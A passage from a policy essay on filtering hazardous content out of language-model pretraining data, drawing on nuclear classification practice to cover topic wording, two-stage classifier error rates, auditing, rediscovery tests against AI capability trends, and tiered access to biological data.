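The last "keep" topic contains its own exception. Similarly, the Code of Federal Regulations presumes that information about nuclear fuel reprocessing is unclassified unless it reveals classified production rates or inventories. It also presumes that information "solely relating to" health, safety or the environment is unclassified. Without the word "solely", an author could make a production manual qualify by adding a chapter on safety.

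The pairs also help to train a machine classifier. A classifier trained on forgers' recipes and random web pages might learn only to recognize text about money. If its harmless examples come from the "keep" column, it has to learn the difference the developer cares about.

Before training anything, the developer should have two people independently apply the topics to the same few hundred documents. If they often disagree about a topic, it is probably badly worded, and no classifier could match both people's judgments. At least one of the two should know the printing trade, because applying an exclusive-use test requires knowing what honest printers need.

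The rule must also specify whether it applies to whole documents or to passages. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from short quotations in English documents. One paragraph in a long article may therefore be worth removing, but deleting the whole article would waste the rest of its text.

### Combinations and sensitive ideas

Suppose a supplier's web page lists the properties of its papers, and a trade journal article explains which properties a banknote-counting machine checks. A forger could use the two together to work out which paper to buy. A derivative classifier could mark a report secret for containing both facts. Excluding documents that contain both does little for a training corpus, because a model trained on the two separate pages may connect the facts even if no document does.

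Quist's keystone principle transfers better. If several public facts together reveal something that needs protection, at least one of them must be removed. The developer should remove the fact with the fewest legitimate uses, probably the machine's checks, wherever it appears. Removing only a handbook that collects such facts is less effective, since the model can still learn them from the original sources scattered elsewhere. The handbook may still be worth removing if its author used expert judgment to pick out the methods that work.

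A few ideas may be dangerous even when stated in one general sentence. The rule should list them separately, with a reason and an expiry date for each, so that these exceptions don't become an excuse for removing general text on every topic. The developer would have to keep this list private, as the Department of Energy does with its detailed guides. A company without access to secrets can list only its own guesses, so a leak of its list would do less damage than a leak of an official one.

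The developer can test this part of the rule by asking the filtered model questions that require two facts from different documents. If the model often answers correctly, the developer has removed the wrong fact or missed some copies of it.

### Error rates in a billion documents

Even a well-worded rule can remove many harmless documents from a very large corpus. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, of which 10,000 are hazardous. A filter with 95 percent recall catches 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500 of them. If its false-positive rate is 0.5 percent, it also removes 999,990,000 × 0.005, or about 5 million, harmless documents. Only about one in 530 removed documents is hazardous.

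A second classifier could then examine only the documents the first one flagged. If it confirmed 98 percent of the correct flags and 5 percent of the false ones, the other flagged documents would return to the corpus.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazardous documents removed | 9,500 | 9,310 |
| Hazardous documents missed | 500 | 690 |
| Harmless documents removed | About 5 million | About 250,000 |
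| Hazardous share of what is removed | 0.19% | 3.6% |
| Overall recall | 95% | 93.1% |
| Overall false-positive rate | 0.5% | 0.025% |

The second stage restores 4.75 million harmless documents and 190 hazardous ones, or 25,000 harmless documents for each hazardous one. Most developers would probably accept that ratio if the hazardous documents were about forging banknotes, but they might not if the documents were about making a biological weapon.

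The calculation depends on measuring the second stage's error rates on documents that the first stage flagged. The harmless documents in that group are the ones that look most like hazardous ones, so a classifier that wrongly keeps 5 percent of them flagged might do far better on random web pages. If both stages react to the same vocabulary, they will make the same mistakes, and the second will save very little.

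A low overall false-positive rate can also hide heavy losses in one field. Suppose 10 million documents in the corpus belong to the sciences closest to the hazard, and four-fifths of the false positives come from them. The first stage alone would then remove 4 million of those documents, or 40 percent, although it removed only 0.5 percent of the harmless documents overall. With both stages, the loss would be 2 percent. The developer should set a separate false-positive limit for each field close to the hazard.

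Recall can mislead in the opposite direction, because the same information often appears in several places. If a method appears in five differently worded documents and the filter has a 93.1 percent chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all five is 0.931⁵, or about 70 percent. Nearly a third of such methods would survive somewhere in the corpus. (This assumes independent errors. A filter that misses one version because of an unusual term may miss them all.)

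### Referring unclear documents

After both stages, the filter still removes about 259,000 documents. The Los Alamos reviewers read one document a minute, a pace that led to serious mistakes. Reading the removed documents at that pace would take about 4,300 hours, or a year's work for two people. At ten minutes each, it would take more than 20 person-years.

The nuclear system's referral procedure can still work if people refer groups of documents. Software can sort the removed text by source and subject, and a reviewer can read 50 documents from each group. If a group doesn't fit any topic, the reviewer refers it to the person responsible for the rule, who decides once for the whole group and adds the decision to the topics. As in the nuclear system, the reviewer shouldn't decide by analogy, because two reviewers might choose different analogies.

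A developer doesn't need the nuclear rule's 90-day limit, because the start of training sets a deadline. Any text still awaiting a decision by then can wait for the next model. If the amount of text awaiting a decision keeps growing, the topics may be too vague or the person responsible may have too little time.

### Auditing the filter

The auditor can easily check what the filter removed. A random sample of 1,000 removed documents should contain about 36 hazardous and 964 harmless ones, and sorting the harmless ones by field will show which fields are losing the most harmless documents.

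Checking what the filter missed is much harder. The 690 missed documents are among almost a billion others, so someone who read a million retained documents at random could expect to find fewer than one. The Department of Energy had the same problem in its archive searches. The auditor needs to look where misses are likely, for example among documents that scored just below the threshold or came from the same sources as known hazardous text.

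The auditor can also plant known hazardous documents, see how many the filter catches, and remove them before training. With 200 planted documents, the measured recall would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points. But the planted documents must resemble those actually in the corpus, and Anthropic's experience with test documents written by an AI model shows how misleading artificial ones can be.

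Someone other than the filter's designer should choose the samples. GAO's complaint about the Department of Energy's samples would apply even more to a company, which has a reason to choose samples that make its filter look good.

### Revising the rule

The Department of Energy must review its guides at least every five years, which is too slow for a developer. A developer should review its rule before each large training run and whenever a test shows that a filtered model can do something the rule was meant to prevent. Every topic on the exclusion list should lapse unless someone renews it, and if the list only gets longer, the reviews aren't working.

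Revising an exclusion rule has less effect than revising a legal one. When officials declassify a subject, people can use the information immediately, but a developer who restores a topic has to train a model on it. Tightening the rule doesn't change weights that people have already downloaded.

### Rediscovery by AI

A developer might also borrow the rediscovery test to decide what is not worth removing. If a filtered model can work out a fact cheaply, deleting the pages that state it accomplishes little. The Smyth rules set the limit at 15 people working for a year, which is about 30,000 hours. Recent results give very different impressions of how much work that is for AI, because they count different things:

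| | What it counts | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smyth rules | Working hours of a group of scientists | About 30,000 |
| METR's time horizon | Hours a skilled person would need for a task that a model completes half the time | Up to 27 |
| Navier–Stokes proof | Running hours of AI agents | 880,000 |
| TheoPhysEval | Separate calculations, each typically taking an expert a day or less | 50 |

The second row comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure measures a task's difficulty, not how long the AI runs. Agents usually finish several times faster than a person would.

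The college laboratory's 30,000 hours are about 1,100 times METR's 27 hours. But the 15 scientists would work at the same time, so no one person's part would exceed 2,000 hours, about 74 times METR's figure. METR finds that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would reach 2,000 hours in just under two years and 30,000 in about three.

Those dates are rough. In its earlier test, METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the others, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which at the current pace would move the dates by only about four months. A more serious problem is that equal multiples of human time aren't equally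 hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nobody knows how hard the step from 27 hours to 2,000 will be.

According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes proof for 88 hours, 29 times as many hours as the college laboratory had. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) notes that the problem had been open for roughly 90 years. The agents solved it in less than four days, so a limit of one calendar year is no longer much of a restriction.

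But an hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a scientist's, because thousands of agents can try different approaches at once and most of their work may lead nowhere. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand workers could each take one. Mathematics also suits trying many approaches at once because a computer can check a formal proof without a laboratory, whereas a forger whose ink smudges has to print another batch.

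For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked experts for unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 98 percent of the answers right at an average cost of under $3 per calculation. If the college laboratory's year consisted of 3,750 such calculations, each taking a person an eight-hour day, AI could do them all for about $11,000.

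These problems applied known techniques, and an expert had already turned each one into a calculation with a definite answer. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists reach that stage late in their research, after choosing a question and working out how to calculate the answer. Models seem weaker at those earlier steps. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

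Reasoning also can't supply a measurement that nobody has published. A model that has only a rough value for one of Manley's nuclear constants can't deduce a more precise one from it. It would need a theory precise enough to calculate the constant, or somebody would have to repeat the experiment. Calculation is sometimes enough, as in the physics problem about patterns in a fluid flowing over a flat plate, which a computer can find by solving known equations. But calculation may be no substitute for measuring how a particular ink soaks into a particular paper, or for experiments in much of biology.

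A developer should therefore run the rediscovery test on the filtered model, giving it the tools that users will have and a fixed budget of money and time. If the model can calculate a fact within the budget, there is little point in removing it, so filtering should concentrate on measured values and the results of trial and error. The developer should not use the test to decide whether to keep complete instructions for the worst capabilities, just as officials never used it to decide whether to publish a bomb design. The developer also has to repeat the test for each new model, because the same budget buys more every year.

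### Tiered access to new data

If the most valuable information comes from measurements, controlling new measurements before publication could do more than filtering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes such controls for biological data that could be used to train AI models. It sorts the data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what a model might learn from it.

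| Level | What a model could learn | Access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes most of biology | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with logs of who uses the data |
| BDL-2 | Certain traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users must prove who they are |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | Someone must approve the use |
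| BDL-4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known forms | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment". They would run their code where the data is stored instead of downloading the data, and only checked results could leave. Health researchers in England and the United States already use such systems for patient records, though not for training large AI models.

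The proposal applies only to newly created data, so it does not try to make public information secret again. It also includes safeguards that a filter lacks. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, a committee would review the decision by a guaranteed deadline, and the scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would cover private companies as well as researchers with government grants.

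The definitions of levels 1 to 4 need rewording. Bloomfield and colleagues criticize an existing policy for asking scientists what they can "reasonably anticipate" from an experiment, but all four definitions refer to data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something. They partly acknowledge this problem, and want an expert board to replace the general descriptions with specific virus families, data types and quantities. They also assume that a model needs laboratory results on how viruses behave, not just genetic sequences. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and if that approach becomes good enough, restricting the higher levels will accomplish less.

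Controls could also slow the response to a new disease. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues proposed controls on biological data in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* (2026). *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this concern about a longer version of their proposal, which would lift the restrictions for a pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That would help once officials had recognized the outbreak, but scientists most need to share data quickly in the first days, when nobody may yet have the authority to lift the restrictions.

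It is also unclear how much data the controls would have to cover. Jaime Yassif of NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls this a key open question and asks whether controlling only data on human pathogens would be enough. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes similar tiers for the finished tools, with criteria for deciding which users are legitimate.

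The levels would be most useful to a developer writing a pretraining filter as labels. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky, so some developers "make their best guess". If a board labeled a dataset, developers could exclude it without judging the biology themselves.

### Whether the legal analogy misleads

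A critic could argue that secrecy laws and filters have too little in common for one to guide the other. Laws bind people and deter violations with the threat of prison, but a filter doesn't stop another company from training a model on everything it removed. The law lets people with clearances or licenses see controlled information, while a filter withholds the knowledge from every user of the model, including vaccine researchers and bank investigators. Someone who disagrees with an official's decision can often appeal. Export law also doesn't restrict published text, which is mostly what a filter removes.

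Some of these differences make a filter easier to justify. Clearances and appeals matter so much in secrecy law because an official's mistake can stop people from reading a document or publishing their own work, which a filter can't do. A developer is also free to choose what to teach its model, much as a library chooses which books to buy, so it doesn't need the law's authority. The developer does need the law's methods for wording topics and handling doubtful cases.

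A developer that runs the model on its own computers can also restore some access by training a second version on the removed text and offering it only to verified researchers. This doesn't work for openly released weights, because everyone gets the same download. Anyone, including a virologist, could fine-tune the open model on the missing papers.

Appeals would work better for fields than for individual papers. Excluding one paper makes almost no difference to a model or to the paper's author, but excluding 40 percent of a field's papers would affect everyone who works in it. The developer could publish its "keep" topics and its false-positive rate for each field, and let scientific societies challenge them.

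The critic's point about other companies is harder to answer. A single developer doesn't control its field as the American government controlled atomic research in 1946. If people can download an equally capable model that was trained on the missing text, the filter makes the developer's model less useful without delaying anyone. Filtering can still be worthwhile when the filtered model is well ahead of the alternatives, or when other developers remove the same material. Before adding a topic to the rule, a developer should check whether other available models can provide the same help.
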